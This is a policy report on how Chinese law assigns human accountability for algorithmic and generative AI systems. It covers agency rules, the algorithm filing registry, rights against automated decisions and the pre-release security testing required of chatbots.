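# How Chinese AI regulation assigns human accountability for algorithmic and generative systems

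## Who counts as responsible in Chinese AI law

China has no general AI law and regulates AI through many separate instruments. Its statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information apply to AI services as to any other online business. Government agencies have added rules for individual technologies: recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media and generative AI (2023), labels for AI-made content (2025) and companion chatbots (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practitioners, calls this a "small-incision" approach. Regulators respond to a new risk with a narrow rule and rely on the older statutes for the rest.

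An AI system cannot owe a duty under Chinese law. The Civil Code recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, and the Hangzhou Internet Court, ruling on a chatbot's false answer, held that AI has no legal personality. Every duty must therefore fall on an organisation or a human being, and regulators mostly place it on the company that offers the service to the public.

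### The layers of norms

How much an instrument can compel depends on who issued it.

| Instrument | Issuer | What it can compel | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Any duty; heavy fines, loss of a business licence, detention | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government's cabinet | Duties, and penalties short of detention | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
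| Agency rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Detailed duties; on its own authority only warnings, public criticism and capped fines | Interim Measures on generative AI |
| Local regulation | Provincial and some city congresses | Duties within the territory, if consistent with national law | Jiangsu's draft AI industry regulation |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration of China | Technical requirements that products and services must meet | GB 45438-2025, on labelling |
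| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration of China | Nothing directly | Various AI security standards |
| Policy opinion | State Council or ministries | Nothing from companies directly; it steers officials and signals later rules | 2026 opinions on AI agents |
| Judicial guidance | Supreme People's Court | How judges apply existing statutes | 2026 opinion on AI disputes |

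Most AI-specific duties are in agency rules, which can impose only limited penalties. Under the Administrative Penalties Law, where no statute or State Council regulation exists, an agency may provide only for warnings, public criticism and fines below a ceiling set by the State Council. For heavier penalties, the agency must rely on a statute. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, for example, refer the regulator to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The legislature can therefore increase the fines AI companies face by amending one of those statutes, without changing the AI rules.

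Standards gain force in a similar way. The Cybersecurity Law requires network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, so a company that ignores a mandatory (GB) standard also breaks the statute. Recommended (GB/T) standards are not directly enforceable, but Legal 500 reports that regulators and industry widely refer to them when assessing compliance. A company that needs a regulator's acceptance before launch therefore probably has less freedom to ignore them than the label "recommended" suggests.

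Policy opinions are not tied to penalties. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other agencies issued opinions on AI agents that cover user control in more detail than any Chinese statute does. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, make the general point that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation without creating a penalty for firms that ignore it.

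The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 created no new statutory duties. 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which announced the opinion, explained that China had no dedicated AI law, so the court had worked from the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and other existing statutes. The opinion is not a formal judicial interpretation, the kind of document that judges may cite as the legal basis of a judgment, but lower courts can still be expected to follow it.

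Provinces have meanwhile begun to legislate on AI without waiting for a national law. Jiangsu's legislature reviewed a draft regulation on the AI industry on 29 July 2026. *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026), a report in the provincial newspaper Xinhua Daily (新华日报), says the drafters had no directly applicable national law to follow and drew on Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the industry. Such regulations are provisional, because any that contradict a national statute or State Council regulation are invalid (Jernite, Chen and colleagues, *China's AI Policies*).

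### The regulators

Several agencies regulate AI. The CAC, which oversees online content, is the closest to a lead regulator. It led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and administers algorithm filing and security assessments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and takes part in standards and ethics review. The State Administration for Market Regulation deals with unfair competition and consumer protection, including discriminatory pricing by algorithm. The Ministry of Public Security pursues fraud, deepfake offences and other crime. Health, drug and financial regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, supports computing infrastructure and co-wrote the opinions on agents.

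Several agencies can therefore regulate the same service. The CAC matters most for consumer chatbots, and it has recently shifted from writing rules to enforcing them. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against AI applications that lacked mandatory filings, had poor content review or did not label AI-generated material, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints.

### Developer, provider, technical supporter, user

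The Deep Synthesis Provisions, the 2023 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, divide duties among providers, technical supporters and users. The generative AI rules of the same year keep the provider and the user. Courts and scholars add the developer. Put together, the terms mean roughly this:

- provider: an organisation or individual that offers the AI service, including, under the generative AI rules, one that offers it through a programming interface (API);
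- technical supporter: an organisation or individual that supplies the technology behind a synthetic-media service;
- user: an organisation or individual that uses the service to produce content or, under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, to copy, publish or transmit it;
- developer: whoever builds or trains the system, a term that the generative AI rules leave undefined.

One company can hold several of these roles. Suppose a laboratory trains a model and sells API access to a start-up, which builds a homework app on it. The start-up is a provider. The laboratory is the developer and appears to be a technical supporter under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but the generative AI rules also refer to interfaces, which can make it a provider as well. If the laboratory kept its model in-house and offered nothing to the Chinese public, the generative AI rules would not apply to it.

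The category of user is just as broad. It covers both a company whose staff draft letters with a chatbot and a teenager making a face-swap video. The Chinese AI rules have no exact counterpart to the EU legal term "deployer", which means an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority and which carries duties. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with Legal Daily (法治日报), Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists the boundaries between developers, providers and users among the matters that future legislation still has to clarify.

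### Primary responsibility

Chinese AI law gives the provider *zhuti zeren*, translated as "primary", "principal" or "entity" responsibility. This means that the organisation running a service must itself keep the service safe and lawful, and that the regulator will turn to it first when something goes wrong.

The idea of primary responsibility comes from the control of internet content. State Council measures of 2000 required website operators to stop transmitting any prohibited material they found, keep a record of it and report it to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 applied much the same requirements to network operators, which include the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them. That law does not use the term "primary responsibility", but the CAC used it in rules on online content that took effect in 2020 and applied it to algorithms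 in 2022. By 2026, the ethics review measures applied it to universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI.

The original approach was harder to apply to generative AI. A social media platform carries what other people write, and under the Cybersecurity Law its duty to remove a post begins when it discovers the post. A chatbot's text has no outside author, because the company's own system generates it. The 2023 rules therefore give the provider the responsibility of a *producer* of online content, which is heavier than a host's.

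Primary responsibility is a concept of administrative law that determines whom the CAC summons, orders to make corrections and fines. Courts decide separately, under the Civil Code, whether an injured person receives compensation. The Hangzhou court held that a generative AI provider's liability depends on fault, so a provider can bear primary responsibility for its service without owing compensation to a particular victim.

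### Four questions, and the Cybersecurity Law's answers

Four questions establish what a rule requires when it makes a provider responsible: who must act before release, who can intervene while the system is in use, what record exists afterwards, and who pays for harm. The Cybersecurity Law sets baseline rules on all four, which apply to both AI services and ordinary websites. Article numbers below follow *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

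Before release, a network operator must set up internal security procedures, designate the people responsible for cybersecurity (Article 23) and meet mandatory standards (Article 24). Key network equipment and specialised security products must also be certified or tested before sale (Article 25), but this requirement does not cover most online services.

While a service is in use, an operator that discovers prohibited information from its users must stop transmitting it, delete it and prevent its spread (Article 49). Regulators can order the operator to take the same steps (Article 52), and if they find a serious security risk, they can call in its legal representative or chief for an interview (Article 58). Article 49 does not specify whether a person or an automatic filter must look for prohibited information, so a company could comply without human review, meaning a person checking a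 particular output.

Operators must keep network logs for at least six months and preserve records of the material they take down. These provisions do not require a log of how an automated system reached a decision.

Regulators can fine both the company and its "directly responsible" managers and staff. The only provision for victims is one sentence in Article 75, under which a violator that harms others bears civil liability "in accordance with law." The terms of compensation therefore have to come from elsewhere, chiefly the Civil Code.

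The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since its adoption, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the law's first clause on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the article the "statutory bedrock" of the whole AI governance regime. That seems too strong, because the main rules on algorithms and generative AI were in force years earlier under older provisions, and Article 20 assigns tasks to the state but none to companies. Legal 500 more accurately describes it as a provision that gives later AI rules a basis in statute without setting detailed compliance obligations.

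The new penalties have more immediate weight. Under the old law, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) sets out, the maximum fine for failing to protect a network was 100,000 yuan (about US$14,300) for an ordinary operator and 1 million yuan for an operator of critical infrastructure such as power or telecommunications. Article 61 now works in steps:

- for a first failure by an ordinary operator, an order to correct it, a warning and possibly a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan;
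- if the operator refuses to correct it or harm follows, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan;
- for severe consequences such as a large data leak, 500,000 to 2 million yuan;
- for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, 2 million to 10 million yuan.

The Library of Congress interprets the highest tier of fines as applying only to critical infrastructure operators, with a maximum of 2 million yuan for everyone else. However, in the translated text, that tier depends on the consequences of the violation and is not expressly limited to one class of operator.

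Article 69 may matter more for a chatbot provider, because it punishes failures to remove prohibited content. Its fines also run up to 10 million yuan, even when no critical infrastructure is involved, and regulators can suspend the business, close the application or revoke the licence. In the most serious cases, a responsible individual faces a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad, which had covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, to any foreign conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity.

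### The status of a general AI law

Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as part of a shift towards sector-specific regulation. During 2026 official language moved back towards a single AI law, though some bodies moved faster than others. In March the NPC Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). On 11 May the government published two annual plans. The State Council's plan called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The Standing Committee's plan matters more because only the legislature can pass a statute. It listed AI as a preparatory item, which meant that the relevant bodies would research and draft a law and lawmakers would review it if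 circumstances allowed.

China still had no unified national AI statute in early November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The article reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, said on 3 November that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation alongside laws on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications. The Standing Committee closed its session three days later, having passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others. The only AI item Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists is the ratification of an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

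China is also adding AI provisions to laws on other subjects. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that draft revisions to the Road Traffic Safety Law, which lawmakers took up in August 2026, contain a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The only proposals for a general AI law come from scholars and have no legal effect. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has suggested a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI, and scholars at China University of Political Science and Law have drafted a risk-based text with fuller liability rules.

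Zhi defends waiting to write a comprehensive AI law. He argues that AI is used in such different settings that a law written too early would contain little beyond general principles, while narrow rules, court cases and local experiments provide material for a better one. He concedes that a drawback of this approach is that algorithm filing and security assessment still rest on agency rules. He wants the legislature to move them into higher-level law eventually, so that they have more authority and are easier to enforce.

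## The 2022 algorithm rules: a public registry and duties to intervene

On 31 December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies issued the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022. The Provisions cover more than recommendation. Article 2 applies them to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work. They therefore cover video feeds, lists of trending searches and the systems that assign meal deliveries to couriers. Article numbers and quotations here follow the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

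*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how the rules came to cover couriers after a public scandal. In September 2020, the magazine Renwu reported that the delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me, which together held almost 98% of the market, set time limits that pushed riders to speed and run red lights. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to loosen the time limits and stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assign and assess deliveries. A month later, the CAC published its draft of the 2022 Provisions, which included a clause on work dispatch.

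### Duties while the algorithm runs

Article 7 gives the provider primary responsibility for the security of its algorithms. The provider must set up systems for reviewing how the algorithms work, conducting ethics reviews, checking information before publication, protecting data and responding to incidents. It must also employ specialised staff in proportion to the size of the service. The provider decides how many people that means and what authority they hold inside the company.

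Article 8 requires providers to regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results, and prohibits them from building models that lure users into addiction or excessive spending. It sets no interval for the reviews and requires no outside reviewer, so a company can have its own engineers do them on a schedule it chooses.

Article 11 comes closest to a duty of human control. Providers must "establish and perfect mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice", and must actively present information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on home pages, trending lists, rankings and pop-up windows. The intervention is thus largely editorial. Staff must be able to change what the algorithm shows the public, but Article 11 does not require anyone to approve a ranking before it appears. Tencent's entry in the CAC's first list of filed algorithms, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*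 (2022), describes an "intervention strategy" that orders the top stories in its news app. Article 14 forbids providers to use algorithms to suppress information or manipulate trending lists in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. In effect, a platform must be able to override its rankings for purposes the state approves, but may not do so for its own.

Article 17 also gives users ways to intervene. Providers must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off, and they must stop recommending immediately when a user turns it off. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags used to target them. Where an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it and bear liability "according to the law", wording as open-ended as that of the Cybersecurity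 Law.

The clause on platform workers, Article 20, is less concrete. Providers must protect workers' pay and rest, and must "establish and perfect" the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set working time and apply rewards and penalties. The article does not set a minimum delivery time or require a human dispatcher, though some companies use one, including the grocery chain Hema. According to its public notice, *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, Hema's software estimates delivery times and assigns orders, and a dispatcher then reassigns batches based on conditions on the ground and reports from riders.

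The penalties divide these duties in a way that matters for anyone relying on them.

| Article | Duty | Penalty set by the 2022 Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Management systems and specialised staff | Warning; fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
| 8 | Regular review of algorithms | Same |
| 11 | Manual intervention | None; other laws and rules apply |
| 17 | Option to switch off personalisation | Same as Article 7 |
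| 20 | Protection of platform workers | None; other laws and rules apply |
| 24 | Algorithm filing | Same as Article 7 |
| 27 | Security assessment | None; other laws and rules apply |

Under Article 31, regulators first issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious, they impose the fine and suspend the service's information updates, which would probably hurt a news or video platform far more than losing 100,000 yuan. If a statute or State Council regulation already penalises the conduct, its penalties apply instead. For manual intervention, worker protection and security assessment, Article 32 refers regulators to other laws and rules without adding a fine. If a provider has no working mechanism for manual intervention, the regulator must therefore find another law or rule that punishes the failure.

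### Meituan's filing

Article 24 requires algorithm filing only from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase the Provisions do not define. The CAC's first list of 30 algorithms, in August 2022, included Meituan's dispatch algorithm, although a food-delivery app is not an obvious forum for public opinion. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* counted 24 companies on that list, all with consumer-facing services.

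A company that launches such a service must file within 10 working days of launch. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to accept a complete filing, issue a number and publish the entry (Article 25). A new service can therefore run for about eight weeks before it appears in the public registry. Incomplete paperwork is the only ground for refusal in Article 25. The company must display its number and a link to the published information in its app or on its website (Article 26). It must also report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

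The contents of a file are known mainly from the CAC's user manual for the filing system, which Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through field by field. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, add the identity documents. For Meituan the split between regulator and public looks like this:

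| Part of the file | What the company submits | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Licence, address, number of users; identity papers of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, with proof of employment; a signed commitment | Company name |
| Product | How users reach each function and what it does | Names of the three Meituan apps involved |
| Algorithm | Type, version, launch date, short description, risks and how the company prevents them | Name, type, filing number and a sentence on purpose |
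| Data | Whether inputs include biometric or identity data; training datasets | Nothing |
| Security self-assessment | A report of up to 20 megabytes | Nothing |
| Public statement | The company's own plain-language text | The text |

The self-assessment is the most substantial part, and the CAC supplies a different template for each type of algorithm. According to Pi and colleagues, the template for dispatch systems is the only one of seven that calls for an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. It omits the content controls in the templates for feeds and search engines.

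Accounts differ on whether companies must name their training datasets. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, say they must, while Pekingnology, working from the same manual, found that companies could leave that part blank. Sheehan and Du also conclude that companies do not appear to hand over the algorithms themselves or their code.

In the public list, Meituan says that its algorithm calculates an order's expected arrival time and matches the order with a rider. According to Sheehan and Du's study of delivery workers, Meituan adds in its longer statement that the app shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. Riders can hold the company to that claim but cannot check it, because Meituan does not explain in the entry how the software calculates the four estimates.

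Filing also does not create a record of what happened on a particular delivery. Article 28 requires providers to keep network logs and give inspectors technical and data support, but it does not specify that the logs must show why the system assigned an order or penalised a rider. The regulator receives the name of a responsible individual at Meituan, but the published list omits it, and the Provisions set no separate penalty for that role.

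Filing is also distinct from security assessment. Article 27 requires public-opinion services to carry out an assessment "according to relevant State regulations", and Article 28 allows regulators to assess an algorithm and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find. Neither article requires a service to pass an assessment before launch.

### Whether anyone must check synthetic media

The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, extended algorithm filing to providers of synthetic media and their technical supporters (Article 19). They also added a duty to check both user inputs and the system's outputs, which has no close parallel in the 2022 rules.

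Article 10 requires providers to "employ technical measures or manual methods" for this review, according to the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Another English version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *China Regulations on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), also has "technical or manual methods". A face-swap app therefore appears to satisfy this requirement if it runs every uploaded photograph and finished video through a classifier, even if no employee looks at any of them. Allen & Overy's law firm summary, *China brings into force regulations on the administration of deep synthesis*, instead says "automated and human methods", which would make human review compulsory, but neither translation supports that reading.

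Other articles impose duties that need staff in practice. Providers must have systems for ethics review and emergency response (Article 7), handle complaints within published time limits (Article 12) and periodically review their algorithms (Article 15). If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must carry out a security assessment or hire a professional body to do it. These staff examine the system as a whole, or a case that someone has complained about, but the Provisions do not require a person to see an output before the user receives it.

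The video platform Youku, whose recommendation algorithm was on the same August 2022 list as Meituan's, describes both automated and human checks in its notice *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Its content-safety algorithm screens uploads and viewers' comments and grades each finding by confidence. The software alone decides high-confidence cases, and staff review low-confidence ones. For Youku's generative assistant, which helps viewers find films, the notice describes an automatic filter on the user's question and a compliance check on the model's answer, but mentions no human reviewer.

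The content-safety design sends human reviewers the cases that the software classifies with low confidence. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but if the software misclassifies something with high confidence, nobody sees the mistake unless a user complains. The notice gives no figures for how often reviewers disagree with the software.

### The right to refuse an automated decision

The Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 addresses human involvement by protecting the people affected by automated decisions. Article 24, as translated in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires organisations that use personal information for automated decisions to make the process transparent and the results fair. They may not use such decisions to set unreasonably different prices. When they personalise content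 or marketing, they must also offer a non-personalised option or an easy way to refuse. Article 17 of the 2022 Provisions builds on this last rule.

The last paragraph of Article 24 also allows people to demand an explanation of any automated decision that may significantly affect their rights and interests, and to refuse to let the organisation make it by automated means alone.

Suppose a delivery platform's software closes a rider's account after a run of late orders. The closure would probably count as significant because it ends the rider's income from that platform, whereas assigning a single order probably would not. The rider could ask why the account was closed and reject the decision if software alone had made it. If a manager had examined the case first, the rider could not reject the decision, because it would no longer be solely automated.

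Article 24's weak point is that it sets no test for whether that manager's involvement is meaningful. A platform could argue that a supervisor who approves a hundred closures with one click has taken part in each. The article also doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. The natural reading is that the company must either have a person make the decision or drop it, but there is no deadline and no rule on whether the account reopens in the meantime.

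The right also depends on the individual to invoke it. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* describes it as a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, which is close to the EU's rule on solely automated decisions. But the Chinese provision is worded as a right to refuse, so a company can apparently automate by default and involve a person only when someone objects. The right has little practical value for people who do not know that software made the decision.

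According to Baker McKenzie, the organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it adopts automated decision-making, and keep the records for at least three years. The records cover the system in general and need not explain the rider's case. The statute's sanctions are much heavier than those of the 2022 Provisions. According to PCPD's *Mainland Law*, a page from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licences.

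### The Chinese and British registers compared

Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithms they use. They read 17 Chinese and nine British official documents to compare the systems' aims, legal basis, scope, required information and disclosure, and then analysed the published entries.

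By November 2025 the Chinese registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had filed only one. Tencent had the most, with 33. Although the registry began with recommendation algorithms, generative AI services made up 67.3% of entries and technical support for generative AI another 20%. Subsidies, as well as compliance, may explain some of the growth, since Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offered up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

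The British register was far smaller, with roughly 80 records by 2025, and it covers government rather than business. But its entries contain much more, including fields for human review, staff training and ways to appeal. Each entry also names a senior responsible owner, so the public can see who is accountable for an algorithm, which the Chinese registry does not show. The British records can be searched online, while the CAC releases its lists as batches of Word documents.

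But nobody outside the British departments checks what they write, and a department that files nothing faces no formal penalty. Pi and colleagues cite a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse. In the tool's 2022 record, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had put the tool on hold and had not added the assessment or updated the record.

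From this contrast, Pi and colleagues argue that a register can do more than inform the public. It can show how a whole industry is developing even when individual entries are poor, give regulators control if registration is compulsory and failure has consequences, and serve as a base for later rules. The Chinese figures support the point about the industry well, since names and categories alone show the shift to generative AI.

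Pi and colleagues' description of the Chinese system as "pre-market approval" needs qualifying, because they treat ordinary algorithm filing and the separate, stricter filing for generative AI as one system. Their own appendix describes review of ordinary filings as a procedural check, and Article 24 allows filing after launch. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, likewise found ordinary filing "relatively easy and largely a formality". However, some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app, which can make filing a condition of launch. Pi and colleagues studied how the registers are designed, and acknowledge that they could not observe how Chinese officials verify what companies submit.

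### Thin entries and an informed regulator

The first list drew immediate criticism. Sheehan and Du found the public descriptions almost devoid of meaningful detail. The entry for the trending list on Weibo, a social media platform, describes a score that adds up searches, discussion and sharing and multiplies the total by an interaction rate, a formula an outsider could have guessed. The Internet Governance Project, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Regulation Begins* (2022), judged the published information not much different from what Facebook and YouTube already offered about their own systems.

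Both also replied that the public list is only part of what the CAC holds. The regulator also has the self-assessment and the technical fields, and it can intervene. On this view, the public entries are deliberately thin, to protect trade secrets and to keep the state in charge of deciding what counts as a risk.

That answers the complaint only if officials can use what they receive, and the evidence that they can is weaker. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials. Companies write the self-assessments themselves, and the lawyers' description of filing as a formality suggests that officials seldom probe them. A more modest reply is easier to defend. Before 2022 the CAC had no systematic list of influential algorithms, and the registry now supplies one, along with a responsible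 person at each company and a starting point for further demands. Sheehan and Du expected the CAC to build on the registry in this way.

Regulators have since used other means to press platforms to change their algorithms. In March 2025 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, opened a website explaining how its recommendations predict user behaviour (TechNode, *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues*, 2025). Two months later, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025) reported that several platforms had reworked their feeds after a CAC campaign against "information bubbles", and that Douyin had added a tool for users to evaluate their content preferences.

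Delivery platforms came under similar pressure. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026) reports that the agency and other city departments urged the three largest platforms in 2025 to revise their algorithms and rules on riders' safety, pay, social insurance and working hours. The benchmark was only a recommended national standard. None of these accounts shows whether officials used the registry's confidential files.

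## Generative AI services: filing and security assessment before release

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must complete a second filing before launch, and this one is stricter than the algorithm registry. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August 2023. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Article numbers below follow the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

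### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank whose staff summarise documents with an in-house model therefore needs no filing, however capable the model is. The Measures also cover foreign services that reach Chinese users, and Article 20 lets the CAC tell other bodies to block services that break the rules.

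Because Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of the chatbot's output, a company can hardly blame an illegal answer on the user's prompt. The provider must also sign an agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and duties. Article 4 prohibits certain output, including incitement to subversion, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

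Suppose a provider learns that its chatbot writes convincing fake police notices. Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting them, remove them, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the regulator. The duty to correct the model goes beyond the older rules for websites, because a model can write the same notice again after one answer is deleted. If the provider finds that a user is sending the notices to fraud victims, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the relevant records and report the case.

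These duties begin when the provider "discovers" the content, and the provider must then act "promptly", with no deadline in days. Article 14 gives no particular employee the authority to suspend the chatbot. Its record-keeping duty covers misuse by users, not ordinary conversations, and Article 11 restricts record-keeping by forbidding providers to unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that can identify users. For general logs, a regulator has to rely on the Cybersecurity Law.

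Article 15 requires the provider to run an accessible complaints channel with published time limits, and Article 18 lets users complain directly to the authorities, but the Measures contain no rule on compensation. Under Article 19, inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

Article 12 requires labels on generated images and video. Since 1 September 2025, separate rules and a mandatory national standard have extended labelling to text and audio. Providers need both a label people can see or hear and an identifier in the file's metadata, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that sells filing services.

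### Two filings for one chatbot

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has fine-tuned an open-source language model and wants to release it as a general-purpose, text-only chatbot in Chinese and English. Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing from public-opinion services, the same undefined category as in the 2022 Provisions. It would be hard to argue that a chatbot that discusses any subject with any member of the public falls outside this category.

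According to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), text generation also falls under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so the company needs an algorithm filing. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement, but its worked example assigns a product's search and ranking algorithms to algorithm filing and its generative component to generative AI filing. About two-thirds of the algorithms in the public registry are generative AI services, which supports Han Kun's account.

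For the second filing, the Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the route from first contact to filing number:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include the service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It assesses the chatbot internally, writes a security assessment report and sets up test accounts.
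4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the chatbot fails, the company changes the documents or the model in line with the office's feedback and applies again.
6. The CAC in Beijing reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. It then issues a number or sends the company back to begin a new filing.

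The company must supply test accounts both with and without its added moderation layer, which lets officials compare the model's own output with what a customer would see. Ordinary algorithm filing involves no comparable testing, so the regulator learns much more about a chatbot than about a delivery platform's dispatch system.

The guide gives no pass mark for the officials' own tests and no timetable. Sabio warns that a full filing can take several months and that delays often arise when the written assessment describes a safeguard that is missing or ineffective in the live product.

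### How many failures a passing model may show

The company would use GB/T 45654-2025 for its internal assessment. This national standard sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and state cybersecurity bodies. The figures here come from the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

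The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, though according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. The main text requires at least 90% of the model's output to be acceptable. The sample sizes and the pass marks for refusals carry less weight because they are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The standard lists 31 risks, and an acceptable answer contains none of them. Eight concern violations of core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which the standard links to sensitive uses such as medical information and automatic control.

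The company writes its own test questions. Its main question bank must hold at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose which risks the remaining 870 cover.

The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything that sounds political. The company should update both sets at least monthly. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords as well, updated weekly.

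| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures a passing model may show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, manual | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 | People |
| Training data, technical | 10% of all items of each type | 98% acceptable | 2 in every 100 | Software |
| Answers, manual | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 | People |
| Answers, technical | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 | Software |
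| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered | People |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused | People |

The Guangzhou chatbot could thus pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in each of the manual and technical rounds, but would fail with more than 100 in either.

This is less lax than it looks because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any other processing. The test therefore leaves out the filters that would block some of those answers in the finished product. However, the standard sets no pass rate for the answers that reach users after filtering.

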